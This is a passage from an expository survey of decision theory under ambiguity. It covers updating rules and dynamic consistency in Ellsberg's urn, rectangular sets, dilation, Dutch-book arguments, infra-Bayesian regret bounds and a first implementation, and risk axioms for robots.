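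If yellow had paid nothing, W would have been higher for red than for black from the start, at 1/3 against 0. The right plan thus depends on what yellow pays, while the news is the same in both cases. Any rule that ignores the payoff on yellow must therefore break one of the two plans, so the problem is not specific to Bayes' rule. For example, *maximum-likelihood updating*, which Gilboa and Schmeidler studied in 1993, keeps only the distributions that gave the news its highest probability. Here that leaves an urn with no yellow balls, so red has probability 1/3 and black 2/3. The rule preserves the plan to bet on black but breaks the plan to bet on red.

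*Consequentialism* means choosing based only on the states and payoffs that are still possible. Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* says that a theory can have any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency and unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, but not all three.

Prior-by-prior conditioning does satisfy a weak consistency axiom, and in 2002 Pires derived the rule from that axiom for maxmin preferences. The axiom says that a gamble is worth c after the news exactly when it would have been worth c before the news with its payoffs in the excluded states replaced by c. For the red bet, W(1, 0, c) = 1/3 for every c ≥ 0, so c = 1/3. For the black bet, W(0, 1, c) = 2c/3 when c is between 0 and 1, which equals c only if c = 0. The rule thus treats yellow as if it paid c rather than the 1 it actually pays. This c is the conditional buying price from Williams's theory. Chandrasekher and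 colleagues prove that for dual-self preferences the same axiom means conditioning every set in the collection prior by prior.

The reversal also depends on ranking gambles by their worst case. Bewley's rule avoids the reversal. Suppose one bet is better than another under every distribution after the news, and the two pay the same if the news doesn't arrive. Then the first bet was already better beforehand. Zierhut (2019), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium*, studies markets where traders have Bewley's incomplete preferences and concludes that prior-by-prior conditioning guarantees dynamic consistency.

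### An update that keeps the excluded payoffs

Infra-Bayesianism gives up consequentialism. Let E be the event that the person learns, and let g be what they would have received if E had not happened. Write fEg for the gamble that pays f if E happens and g otherwise. The updated functional is

I_E(f) = [I(fEg) − I(0Eg)] / [I(1Eg) − I(0Eg)].

Only the term I(fEg) depends on f, so the new ranking of gambles on E is the old ranking of the same gambles completed with g. The person therefore never has a reason to change the plan. Subtracting and dividing only restore normalisation. The denominator is the difference in value between receiving 1 on E and receiving 0 there.

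If I is an ordinary expected value, the part of each term that comes from g cancels, and the formula reduces to Bayes' rule. An expected-utility maximizer, unlike someone who values hedges, can therefore ignore the outcomes that the excluded states would have produced.

In the urn, E is "not yellow" and g is 1. Before the news, a gamble completed in this way is worth

min over b of f(red)/3 + b f(black) + 2/3 − b,

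where b runs from 0 to 2/3. This expression is 0 for f = 0 and 1 for f = 1, so it is already the updated functional. It values the red bet at 1/3 and the black bet at 2/3, which keeps the plan.

Other payoffs on yellow give other functionals. The mass in the table is the total weight of each measure that represents the updated functional.

| Payoff on yellow | Value of red after the news | Value of black after the news | Masses |
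|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 to 3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 to 3/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 to 1 |

When yellow pays 0, the worst case is an urn with as many yellow balls as possible. That urn has no black balls, so a ball that isn't yellow must be red. When yellow pays 1, the worst case for these bets has no yellow balls. In general, a low payoff if E is false gives the most influence to distributions under which E was unlikely, and a high payoff gives the most to those under which E was likely. The high payoff seems more sensible for an agent that doesn't care what happens if E is false.

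The update is undefined when the payoff on the observed event makes no difference to W. Suppose we learn that the ball is black, and the other colours pay 0. The denominator is then W(0, 1, 0) = 0, because the urn may hold no black balls. This resembles conditioning on an event of probability zero, but here the failure also depends on g, the payoff on the other colours. If they pay 1, the denominator is 2/3 and the update works.

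The formula also handles several hypotheses at once. Suppose you give equal weight to Ellsberg's urn and to an urn known to hold 30 balls of each colour. To update the mixture, you update each hypothesis and multiply its weight by its denominator. If yellow pays 1, the denominators are 1 and 2/3, so Ellsberg's urn gets weight 3/5. If yellow pays 0, the denominators are 1/3 and 2/3, so Ellsberg's urn gets weight 1/3. With ordinary probabilities, the denominator is the probability of the news, so this update generalizes the usual rule for weighing hypotheses.

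### What happens to the axioms

When the payoff on yellow is set to 1, the updated functional equals f(red)/3 + (2/3) × min(f(black), 1). If no payoff exceeds 1, the minimum is just f(black), so the functional is an ordinary expected value with probability 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black, which agrees with maximum-likelihood updating.

It behaves differently for payoffs above 1. It values a sure 2 at 4/3, because yellow, which pays only 1, is now the bad outcome. Constant additivity fails, and this can reverse choices. The black bet is better than the red bet, by 2/3 to 1/3, but if we add 1 to every payoff on the surviving colours, the red bet is better, by 4/3 to 1. Neither a set of probabilities nor a penalty can produce this reversal.

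The measure for each b has mass 1/3 + b and comes with a bonus of 2/3 − b. The mass and bonus sum to 1, so the functional is cohomogeneous, meaning it scales distances from 1. W was crisp, so learning turned a set of probabilities into a more general object.

| Update | What it preserves | What it can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Prior by prior | The worst-case form, with all its axioms | The plan |
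| Infra-Bayesian, excluded states pay 0 | The plan and homogeneity | Constant additivity |
| Infra-Bayesian, excluded states pay 1 | The plan and cohomogeneity | Constant additivity |
| Infra-Bayesian, other excluded payoffs | The plan, monotonicity and concavity | Homogeneity, cohomogeneity and constant additivity |

Normalisation, monotonicity and concavity survive every infra-Bayesian update that doesn't fail, since completing gambles with g preserves their order and mixtures. An agent that starts with a set of probabilities and updates this way must therefore be able to use functionals that no set of probabilities represents.

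Constant additivity survives if every distribution in the set gives the news the same probability, because all the updated measures then have mass 1. For example, "not red" has probability 2/3 whatever the urn contains. After that news the functional is min(f(black), f(yellow)), regardless of f(red), and prior-by-prior conditioning gives the same result.

### Rectangular sets

We can also restrict the sets instead of changing the update. A set of probabilities is *rectangular* for a piece of news if it contains every distribution we can build by taking the probabilities of the possible news items from one member and the probabilities given each item from any members, possibly a different one for each item. We can then compute the worst case over the whole set in two stages, by finding the lowest expectation given each item and then the lowest expectation of those values.

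Epstein and Schneider (2002) prove in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* that if a person has maxmin preferences at every stage and receives payoffs only at the end, the preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if the set of priors is rectangular and the person conditions each prior separately. They also assume that no possible event is negligible. Chains of crisp infradistributions have the same structure, because each link takes its own worst case.

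The set of probabilities for Ellsberg's urn is rectangular for news about red but not for news about yellow. "Not yellow" is certain if the urn has no yellow balls, and red is certain after we learn "not yellow" if the urn has no black balls. Combining the first urn's probability of "not yellow" with the second urn's probability of red given "not yellow" produces an urn with only red balls, which contradicts the known count of 30 red balls. The smallest rectangular set containing the original set must include this urn.

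| Bet | Original set | Smallest rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red-or-yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black-or-yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

The enlarged set makes you consistent because you plan to bet on red from the start. In the published version of the paper, Epstein and Schneider (2003) find the same reversal when the probability of black lies between 1/6 and 1/2. Enlarging the set lowers the minimum probability of black-or-yellow from 2/3 to 4/9 and leaves that of red-or-yellow at 1/2. They consider Ellsberg's ranking intuitive even when news will arrive, and conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings.

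They see no such conflict in other settings, such as a random walk in which the chance of an upward step lies in the same interval at every step, whatever has happened before. Any choice of intervals for the steps generates a rectangular set. They also distinguish the set of probability laws that a person considers possible from the set that represents the person's preferences, which may be larger because it includes the effects of reasoning backwards from the last stage.

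The enlargement can still lose information. Suppose a coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. Two tosses then match with probability at least 1/2. The smallest rectangular set lets the chance of heads change after the first toss, to 0.4 after heads and 0.6 after tails, so the lowest probability of a match is 0.4. A person who uses this set no longer takes into account that the chance of heads is the same on both tosses.

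### Penalties over time

The same idea works for penalties. In a second paper of 2006, on *dynamic variational preferences*, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini gave the condition that makes penalties consistent over time. If payoffs come only at the end and there is no discounting, it is

c(p) = γ(p on the news) + Σ p(E) c_E(p given E).

The first term penalizes the probabilities of the news items. The second is the expected value of the penalties that apply after each item. The equation follows because the person works backwards, minimizing first after each item and then over the probabilities of the items. If all penalties are 0 or infinite, the equation reduces to rectangularity.

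Relative entropy satisfies this equation if the person updates the best guess by Bayes' rule. With a best guess of 1/3 for each colour, the red and black bets are equally good after the news, as red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow were before it. But this penalty avoids the conflict because it cannot reproduce Ellsberg's choices, which cause it. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) gives a condition similar to rectangularity for smooth ambiguity.

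When people discount the future, penalties also tend to make them prefer learning an outcome early, even if they can do nothing with the information. Strzalecki studies people who apply the same functional I in every period and multiply next period's value by a discount factor β. Suppose a gamble f pays off in two periods. Its value now is βI(βf) if its outcome becomes known after one period, and β²I(f) if it becomes known only at the end. The first value is at least as large because concavity and I(0) = 0 give I(βf) ≥ βI(f). For a bet of 1 on a fair coin, with θ = 1 and β = 0.9, I(βf) is 0.352 and βI(f) is 0.342.

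This preference for early news disappears only under positive homogeneity, and gambles that come with other payments require constant additivity as well. Strzalecki proves that among the standard uncertainty-averse models, only maxmin always implies indifference to timing. Modeling caution with a penalty therefore also introduces a preference for early news.

### Keeping a plan or expecting to break it

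Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed in 2007 that a person should keep maxmin but choose which distributions to condition so that the original plan remains optimal. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, work through an example equivalent to the bets above. If the plan is to bet on black, the person discards every distribution in which black has a probability below 1/6. After the news, the probabilities of black and red each range from 1/3 to 2/3. Both bets are worth 1/3, so the person is willing to follow the plan. If the plan is to bet on red, the person keeps the whole set, and the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3 after the news.

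Hanany and Klibanoff's rule resembles the infra-Bayesian update in using information about what might have happened, but it preserves less of the original ranking. It makes the planned bet at least as good as the alternative, while the infra-Bayesian update keeps the values from before the news, 2/3 for black and 1/3 for red. No set of probabilities can preserve the whole ranking here, because the ranking violates constant additivity. The infra-Bayesian update requires only the payoffs in the excluded states, while Hanany and Klibanoff's rule also depends on which other plans were available.

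*Consistent planning*, which Siniscalchi defends, keeps consequentialism and gives up dynamic consistency. You predict what you will prefer after the news and choose the best plan among those you will actually follow. In the urn example, you know that you will bet on red after hearing "not yellow". You would commit to black before hearing the news if you could.

### Are the choices irrational?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that these problems discredit Ellsberg's choices themselves. They call a choice rational if the person would not regret it once its consequences were explained. They describe a different embarrassing consequence for each way of responding to new information.

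A naive person, who conditions prior by prior without foreseeing the reversal, can end up with a bet that is worse in every state than another they could have taken. Suppose you can take the red-or-yellow bet for free, or pay 0.01 for the right to choose between red and black after the news, with yellow still paying 1. You pay, because you plan to bet on black. After the news you bet on red instead, so you end up with the red-or-yellow bet minus 0.01.

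A person who foresees the reversal avoids this loss but may refuse free information. They would choose black-or-yellow, worth 2/3, before hearing whether the ball is yellow, but red-or-yellow, worth 1/3, afterwards. They would therefore pay up to 1/3 not to hear.

A person who sticks to the plan seems to care about sunk costs. Suppose yellow pays 0 unless you spend 0.3 in advance to raise its payoff to 1. You invest, because betting on black or yellow is worth about 0.367 after subtracting the 0.3, while betting on red is worth only 1/3. If you then learn that the ball isn't yellow, you stick to the plan and bet on black. If the investment had cost more than 1/3, you would not have made it, and you would have bet on red. Once you know the ball isn't yellow, the two situations differ only in how much you have already spent.

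Siniscalchi agrees that naive planning is indefensible but rejects the other two objections. The person who refuses the news gives up information in order to commit, since choosing early is the only way to make sure of betting on black. If people could commit without refusing information, nobody in this theory would refuse it, because they could commit to ignoring it.

He varies the example to separate the two effects. Suppose one option pays on red or yellow and the other only on black. The person may first learn whether the ball is yellow. Without this news, their best choice is the first option, worth 1/3. With the news and the power to commit, they could plan to take the second option if the ball isn't yellow and the first if it is. That plan pays on black or yellow and is worth 2/3, so the news adds 1/3. Without commitment, they would take the first option in either case and get 1/3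 again, so losing the power to commit exactly cancels the value of the news.

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, offers another defence, which concerns the contingencies people themselves envisage. On this account, a person turns down free information only if accepting it would compromise other information they expected to receive.

Siniscalchi replies to the charge about sunk costs that dependence on the wider context defines theories without consequentialism, so pointing it out is not an argument against them. He shares some of the critics' unease about them, however, because the same news can lead a person to perceive different amounts of ambiguity in different decision problems. The example also proves less about sunk costs than it seems to, because your bet changes in response to the higher payoff on yellow that the investment bought. You would also switch to black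 if someone raised that payoff for free. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism (2020)* gives a reason from public policy for dropping consequentialism, which is that policy makers may care how they reached a decision as well as what it leads to, for example in health care.

The dispute is about whether a hedge still matters once part of it has become irrelevant. Black was attractive because it hedged yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein say that after the news there is nothing left to hedge, so only a mistake could make the person stay with black. A defender of the plan can answer that the person chose it as a whole, and that switching to red whenever the ball isn't yellow produces the red-or-yellow bet, which they had already rejected. Both arguments are coherent, and neither follows from the axioms for choices at a single moment.

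Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute the choices in Ellsberg's experiment to a misapplied habit. Outside the laboratory, the person offering a bet often knows more or can influence the odds, as a used-car seller does, so avoiding unknown odds is sensible. Subjects apply this habit in the experiment even though nobody can manipulate the urn. This could explain their behaviour without a new functional, but it doesn't tell a person who lacks evidence which single distribution to adopt. In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) acknowledge that Bayesian methods leave open what makes beliefs reasonable.

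Rectangular sets avoid all three problems, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein raise a fourth. Ellsberg's set is rectangular if the news is about red but not if it is about yellow, though neither kind of news is unusual. They argue that a theory of rational choice should specify how to respond to whatever information a person receives.

### Dilation

Prior-by-prior conditioning can also make a person less certain no matter what they learn. Suppose you toss a fair coin and, independently, a second coin whose chance of heads, q, could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tells you only that the two coins landed on the same side.

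Both coins land heads with probability q/2, and both land tails with probability (1 − q)/2. The probability of a match is therefore 1/2 for every q, and the probability that the fair coin landed heads, given a match, is

(q/2)/(1/2) = q.

This probability was exactly 1/2 before the news, and now it could be anything from 0 to 1. If the coins differ, the probability is 1 − q, which covers the same range. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman called this effect *dilation* in a 1993 paper.

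The wider range is reasonable because a match links the fair coin to the unknown one. If you knew that the second coin nearly always landed heads, a match would be strong evidence that the first had landed heads too. Since you don't know q, the second coin's chance of heads, you don't know whether a match is evidence for heads or tails on the first.

Under maxmin, a bet that pays 1 if the fair coin lands heads is worth 1/2 before you hear whether the coins match and 0 afterwards, whichever answer you hear. If you choose this bet over a sure 0.4, and someone offers you 0.1 for it after you hear the answer, you accept in either case. You end up with 0.1 when you could have had 0.4.

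The smallest rectangular set avoids this by lowering the value of the bet to 0 in advance, which loses the information that the first coin is fair. Maximum-likelihood updating doesn't help either, because every q gives the news the same probability, so the rule discards none of them. Zierhut finds that the rule does keep ambiguity from spreading in his market model.

The infra-Bayesian update can preserve the plan to keep the bet. Let x be a gamble's payoff if both coins land heads and y its payoff if both land tails. Suppose that if the coins differ, you will keep the bet on the fair coin, so g pays 1 when that coin lands heads. The functional after a match is then min(x, y + 1). It assigns 1 to the bet and 0.1 to a sure 0.1, so you keep the bet. The value of 1 means that the bet is as good as a sure 1 after a match, given what you will hold if the coins differ, not that you are certain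 to win.

The result depends on that last condition. If you expect to accept 0.1 when the coins differ, the functional after a match is min(x, y), so the bet is worth 0 and you accept 0.1 after a match too. Keeping the bet in both cases is therefore stable, and so is selling it in both cases, although keeping it is worth 1/2 in advance and selling it only 0.1. The update stops you from abandoning a good plan, but to find that plan you have to compare whole plans before the news.

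## Arguments about what an artificial reasoner should satisfy

The designer of an artificial reasoner has to decide which axioms it should satisfy, and experiments with urns can only show which ones people satisfy. The arguments about this choice are based on betting losses, guarantees about learning, how easily beliefs can be combined and computed, and standards for safety and accuracy. They support different axioms, and several have premises that include part of their conclusions.

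### Betting

Suppose a reasoner will buy any gamble f at the price I(f), in any amount and together with any other gambles. The reasoner avoids sure loss if some distribution p gives every gamble f an expected value of at least I(f). Each purchase then has an expected gain of 0 or more under p, so any combination of purchases does too and cannot lose money in every state. Conversely, if the reasoner avoids sure loss, such a p exists by a separation theorem.

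Sets of probabilities pass this test. Penalties pass too, because I(f) is never above the expected value under a distribution with penalty 0. The threat of a sure loss is therefore no reason to accept positive homogeneity. Pelessoni and Vicig point out that avoiding sure loss doesn't require monotonicity either. The mean-variance functional M is not monotone but passes, because it never exceeds the mean. Walley's coherence requires a set, but a reasoner that violates it need not lose anything. The violation may be only that the reasoner offers less for some gamble than its other prices imply.

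| Functional | Avoids sure loss? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Set of probabilities | Yes | Never above the expected value under any member |
| Penalty | Yes | Never above the expected value under a distribution with penalty 0 |
| Homogeneous or cohomogeneous infradistribution | Yes | One of its measures has mass 1 and bonus 0 |
| Infradistribution in general | Not always | It may have no such measure |
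| Choquet integral | Only if the capacity's core is not empty | Each member of the core gives an upper bound |
| α-maxmin | Not always | Ten bets on the ten-colour urn cost 1.6 and pay 1 |

An infradistribution that fails is

h(f) = min(1.5E(f), 0.5E(f) + 0.5),

where E is the expected value under one fixed distribution. It is normalised, monotone and concave. But it gives a sure 0.5 the value 0.75, so a reasoner that paid this price would lose 0.25 for certain.

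A defender of h can reply that only the ranking of gambles matters. Since h rises whenever E rises, it ranks gambles exactly as expected value does. Given a choice between keeping 0.75 and taking a sure 0.5, the reasoner keeps the 0.75, which h values at 0.875. The highest price this ranking justifies for f is E(f), the largest s for which f − s is at least as good as 0, so h(f) is not a price.

The reply works for every infradistribution I. Let the price π(f) be the largest s with I(f − s) ≥ 0. Then π is constant additive by definition, and it inherits monotonicity and concavity from I. It is therefore a penalty functional and avoids sure loss. The buyer pays the same amount in every state, so prices are constant additive whether or not I is.

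The betting argument also depends on the reasoner valuing each purchase as if it held nothing else. With the earlier capacity that gives each of two states the weight 0.6, a reasoner that prices the two bets separately pays 1.2 for a sure payoff of 1. But a reasoner that considers its total holdings buys one bet for 0.6 and refuses the other, because the second purchase would leave it with a sure loss of 0.2. Since it never accepts a trade that lowers the value of its total holdings, no series of trades can end in a sure loss, however optimistic the functional. Ruling out optimism by this argument therefore requires the assumption that the sum of two acceptable gambles is always acceptable, which is equivalent to superadditivity given constant additivity.

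A *Dutch book* is a collection of trades that guarantees a loss. De Finetti let an opponent combine any bets, on either side, which led to a single probability. *Coherence without additivity* (Diecidue and Maccheroni, 2003) restricts which gambles the opponent may combine. Ruling out Dutch books made of comonotonic gambles leads to Choquet expectations, and ruling out those made of affinely related gambles leads to minimum expectations.

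Two gambles are affinely related if one is a multiple of the other plus a constant. If a reasoner buys and sells each at a single price, it can avoid a loss only if I(af + c) = aI(f) + c. The α-maxmin rule also satisfies this equation, so deriving a minimum expectation over a set of probabilities requires some form of aversion to ambiguity as well. Which axioms follow therefore depends largely on which trades are permitted, and that choice needs its own defence, such as the claim that comonotonic gambles cannot hedge each other.

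### Learning when no hypothesis is exactly true

Guarantees for Bayesian learners usually assume *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, call this unrealistic for an agent in the physical world. The world is far more complex than the agent, so any hypothesis class containing an exact description of it would be too large to use. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, adds that realizability fails for agents that modify themselves, interact with other agents or are part of the environment they model.

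Infra-Bayesianism replaces exact hypotheses with partial ones. A partial hypothesis assigns to each action a set of distributions over outcomes, and it is true if the actual distribution is always in the set. The distribution may vary within the set from round to round and may depend on the agent's earlier actions. The approach requires at least one partial hypothesis to be true, but it doesn't require a true exact hypothesis.

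*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of an algorithm that sets a city's traffic lights each day. The expected number of leisure trips residents make is fixed, but the algorithm doesn't know it. The split between trips to the beach and trips to the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves. A hypothesis specifies the expected total and leaves the split open, so the algorithm can learn the total without modeling people's taste in films.

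The measure of success is *regret*. An agent that knew the true hypothesis could choose the action with the highest worst-case expected reward. Regret over T rounds is T times that reward minus the agent's expected total reward in the least favourable environment that fits the hypothesis. If regret grows more slowly than T, the agent's average expected reward per round approaches or exceeds that highest worst-case reward.

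This definition already contains the worst-case rule, so regret bounds can show that a reasoner using the rule can learn, but they cannot prove that a reasoner should use it. The more ambitious benchmark, the best fixed action in hindsight, is sometimes unattainable. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which regret against it grows exponentially with episode length. The weaker benchmark is less pessimistic than it looks, because if several hypotheses are true, low regret on all of them means doing about as well as the most favourable one guarantees.

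### Which functionals can an agent learn?

Kosoy studies bandits, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and sees only that action's outcome. The regret bound over N rounds grows like √N, apart from logarithmic factors, but only like log N if the hypotheses have a positive gap. A positive gap means, roughly, that whenever a bad action is optimal under an overly optimistic hypothesis, the action's outcomes differ noticeably from those the hypothesis predicts.

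These results cover a narrower class than crisp infradistributions. Each set must be *affine*, meaning that linear equations define it, with no inequalities except that probabilities can't be negative. The set for Ellsberg's urn is affine because the equation p(red) = 1/3 defines it, but the set of coins with a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6 is not, because defining it takes further inequalities.

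Kosoy made this assumption because it makes regret bounds much easier to derive, but also found that regret can grow faster without it. In one family of problems, where each hypothesis comes close to being a single linear inequality in D dimensions, any algorithm's regret grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). The exponent is 0.8 for D = 11 and 0.9 for D = 21, and it approaches 1 as D increases, so no single exponent below 1 can bound regret in every dimension.

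Appel and Kosoy allow any closed convex sets, which covers all crisp infradistributions on finitely many outcomes. They define a quantity that measures how much reward an agent must give up to tell hypotheses apart, and show that the rate at which it shrinks largely determines whether regret can grow like a power of T below 1. For Kosoy's affine bandits, they keep the √T rate, but their bound grows with the dimension of the hypothesis class instead of its square. For episodes with finitely many states and actions, they improve an earlier bound's growth from T^(2/3) to √T, which reduces that factor from 10,000 to 1,000 over a million episodes.

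The result for finitely many states shows that inequalities need not prevent learning. Appel and Kosoy replace each hypothesis with a weaker one, which pairs each state with a recommended action and implies only that this action guarantees at least a certain expected value. The bound still grows like √T, but it also grows with the number of states. The case for affine sets is therefore strongest when the space of outcomes is large.

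Their method for estimating the environment works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that bets against the market's forecast whenever the two disagree. A true hypothesis would make money from persistent errors, but the bettors' total wealth is fixed, so the errors cannot persist. Another bettor always bets on lower rewards. Without it, the forecast could agree with a true hypothesis and still be too high. For example, if the hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 and the actual reward is always 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 never contradicts it.

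Kosoy's algorithm is also optimistic, but only about which hypothesis is true. It keeps every hypothesis that the data have not ruled out and picks the action with the highest worst-case value under any of them. If the hypothesis that gives this value is right, the agent does well, and if it is wrong, the outcomes help to rule it out. While learning, the algorithm values each action by a maximum of minimums, as in the dual-self representation, so the functional that guides its choices need not be concave. The learning results support taking the worst case within a hypothesis, but not across hypotheses.

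Penalties are another way to handle a false hypothesis, because their guarantee weakens gradually as the true distribution moves away from the favoured ones. Appel and Kosoy discuss a similar approach in learning theory, in which regret can grow linearly in T at a rate that depends on the distance between the environment and the nearest model. They object that this usually requires a model to be approximately right in every state, while realistic models often fail badly outside some region. A set of distributions can represent such a model by leaving the distribution unspecified outside that region.

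Kosoy thinks it is unclear which infradistributions agents need. The learning results suggest affine sets, which may also allow efficient algorithms. But cohomogeneous functionals, which are more general than crisp ones, seem to work better for the part of the programme that treats the agent as part of the physical world. In infra-Bayesian logic, which represents statements by infradistributions, the operation "and" is continuous for cohomogeneous functionals. Some class may combine these advantages, but nobody has identified one.

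### A first implementation

Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for small problems without lasting states. In one experiment, each of two actions gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability that may change at every step. This probability stays between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first action and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always picks the second, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It does so even if the first action keeps giving more reward, because an adversary could lower that action's probability once the agent switches. A Bayesian agent whose prior is concentrated on an unfavourable case may pick the first action, but Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that one with a uniform prior also picks the second.

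Another experiment includes real traps. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In risky worlds, the action that gives the reward more often also has some chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky and instead prepares for the worse case. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always choose the action with the highest expected reward.

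| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The set protects the agent against a badly wrong prior but gives it no advantage over a Bayesian with the right one. In mostly safe worlds, the agent's regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian's. Aryal and colleagues report that the agent's regret grows linearly with time, so this implementation does not yet achieve the theory's √T rate. The experiments support using a set when a designer cannot trust any prior and the possible losses are large. They don't test whether a penalty on the risky hypothesis would be a better compromise.

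### Combining beliefs

A reasoner often has to combine a belief about one variable with a belief about another. The functional I describes its belief about the first variable and, for each value s of that variable, the functional K_s describes its belief about the second. The reasoner values a gamble on both variables by applying K_s for each s and then applying I to the results. Restricting the joint functional this defines to gambles on the first variable, which is called *projecting* it, should give back I.

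As with chains over time, a gamble on the first variable is a constant once s is known. Projection therefore works in general only if K_s assigns every constant its own value. For infradistributions on all bounded gambles, this condition is equivalent to constant additivity.

Suppose the first variable is a fair coin and the second has two states. Whatever the coin shows, K assigns the value min(x, 0.5y + 0.5) to a payoff of x in the first state and y in the second. A bet that pays 2 on heads and 0 on tails should be worth 1. But K assigns 1.5 to a sure 2 and 0 to a sure 0, so the joint functional assigns the bet 0.75. Adding the second variable has changed the bet's value, even though that variable doesn't affect what the bet pays.

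The argument is weaker if payoffs stay between 0 and 1. Homogeneous and cohomogeneous functionals assign every constant in that range its own value, so projection works without full constant additivity.

Under constant additivity, the value of a bet can also depend on the order in which the variables are evaluated. Suppose one coin is fair, the other has an unknown chance of heads between 0 and 1, and a bet pays 1 if they match. If the fair coin comes first, the worst case for the unknown coin is always a mismatch, so the bet is worth 0. If the unknown coin comes first, the fair coin matches it half the time, so the bet is worth 1/2. The values differ because only the first order lets the unknown coin's chance of heads depend on how the fair coin landed. A designer has to decide whether the joint belief should allow that dependence.

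### The cost of computing values

Computing costs depend more on how a belief is described than on which axioms it satisfies.

| Belief about n states | What to store | How to value a gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Set with m corners | m distributions | Take the lowest of m expected values |
| Set with k linear constraints | k inequalities | Solve a linear program |
| Entropy penalty | One distribution and θ | Apply the closed formula |
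| Other convex penalty | A function on distributions | Solve a convex optimisation problem |
| Capacity | Up to 2ⁿ − 2 weights | Sort the payoffs and use at most n − 1 weights |

With 20 states, a capacity can require more than a million weights, although valuing one gamble uses at most 19 of them. A belief function with only a few masses takes much less space. Dropping positive homogeneity or constant additivity need not add much computation. A general infradistribution with m corners requires m integrals and m additions, while a set of probabilities with m corners requires m integrals. Aryal and colleagues store beliefs as infradistributions in this form. The step before rescaling in their update is linear, so the update never creates new corners and storage doesn't grow as the agent learns.

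The larger computational burden comes from the number of time steps. With 10 possible outcomes per step, 20 steps produce 10²⁰ histories, too many to list under any of these descriptions. Chains of functionals avoid listing them when the agent can work backwards one step at a time and the number of states stays small. The learning theory does not yet establish whether these conditions are enough for efficient learning. Kosoy's analysis leaves out computing time. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for finitely many states is not efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the √T rate.

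### Axioms for robots that assess risk

Engineers usually have a robot minimise its expected cost or its worst possible cost. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, find both unsatisfactory for a self-driving car. Knowing that the car does not crash on average would not reassure a passenger, and a car that must never crash could not drive at all. They look for rules between these two extremes by imagining an agency that requires the robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover its possible costs. A risk metric ρ gives the deposit for each uncertain cost. As with capital requirements, superadditivity becomes subadditivity.

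| Axiom | Majumdar and Pavone's reason |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A robot that costs at least as much in every state needs at least as large a deposit |
| Constant additivity | A fixed extra charge adds the same amount to the deposit |
| Positive homogeneity | Multiplying every cost by the same number only changes the units |
| Subadditivity | Two robots or tasks can hedge each other |
| Comonotonic additivity | Costs that rise and fall together offer no such benefit |
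| Law invariance | Tasks with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit |

The risk metrics that satisfy all these axioms are the *distortion risk metrics*, which are Choquet integrals whose capacity depends only on the probability of each event. The best-known example is Conditional Value at Risk, the average cost in the worst cases, where a chosen level sets the share of cases included. At a level of 50%, it is the rule discussed earlier that takes the average payoff in the worse half of cases. The expected cost and the worst possible cost also satisfy all the axioms. Majumdar and Pavone hope their axioms will be as influential as similar ones were in finance, where the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced Value at Risk with Conditional Value at Risk in its 2014 guidelines on market risk.

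They confuse a change of units with a change in costs when they argue for positive homogeneity. Converting dollars to cents multiplies the number on the deposit by 100 without changing the robot's situation, whereas doubling every cost in dollars leaves the owner with twice as much to lose. An entropy penalty handles the change of units correctly if we also convert θ, yet it is not positively homogeneous. Föllmer and Weber's objection to the axiom in finance applies here too.

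Majumdar and Pavone suggest, in support of subadditivity, that if one robot fails, the other can make up for the loss. But a second robot that prevents part of the damage changes the costs themselves, whereas the axiom takes the costs as given and compares the deposit for their sum with the separate deposits. Diversification is a better reason, since two sets of costs are unlikely to be high at the same time.

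Law invariance is the most restrictive of the axioms because it assumes a probability distribution that the designer trusts. A designer may have no such distribution for a robot in an unfamiliar city. Majumdar and Pavone discuss rules that take the worst expected cost over several distributions, and note that some of these violate their axioms. The functional W is one of these rules. It reproduces Ellsberg's choices, which no law-invariant functional can do. Comonotonic additivity also depends on having a trusted distribution, as the example of two equally likely states showed.

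Law invariance is also poorly suited to insurance, an application that Majumdar and Pavone mention. The extra caution disappears if even one uncertain cost trades without friction, as it does with the insurance prices that Liebrich discusses.

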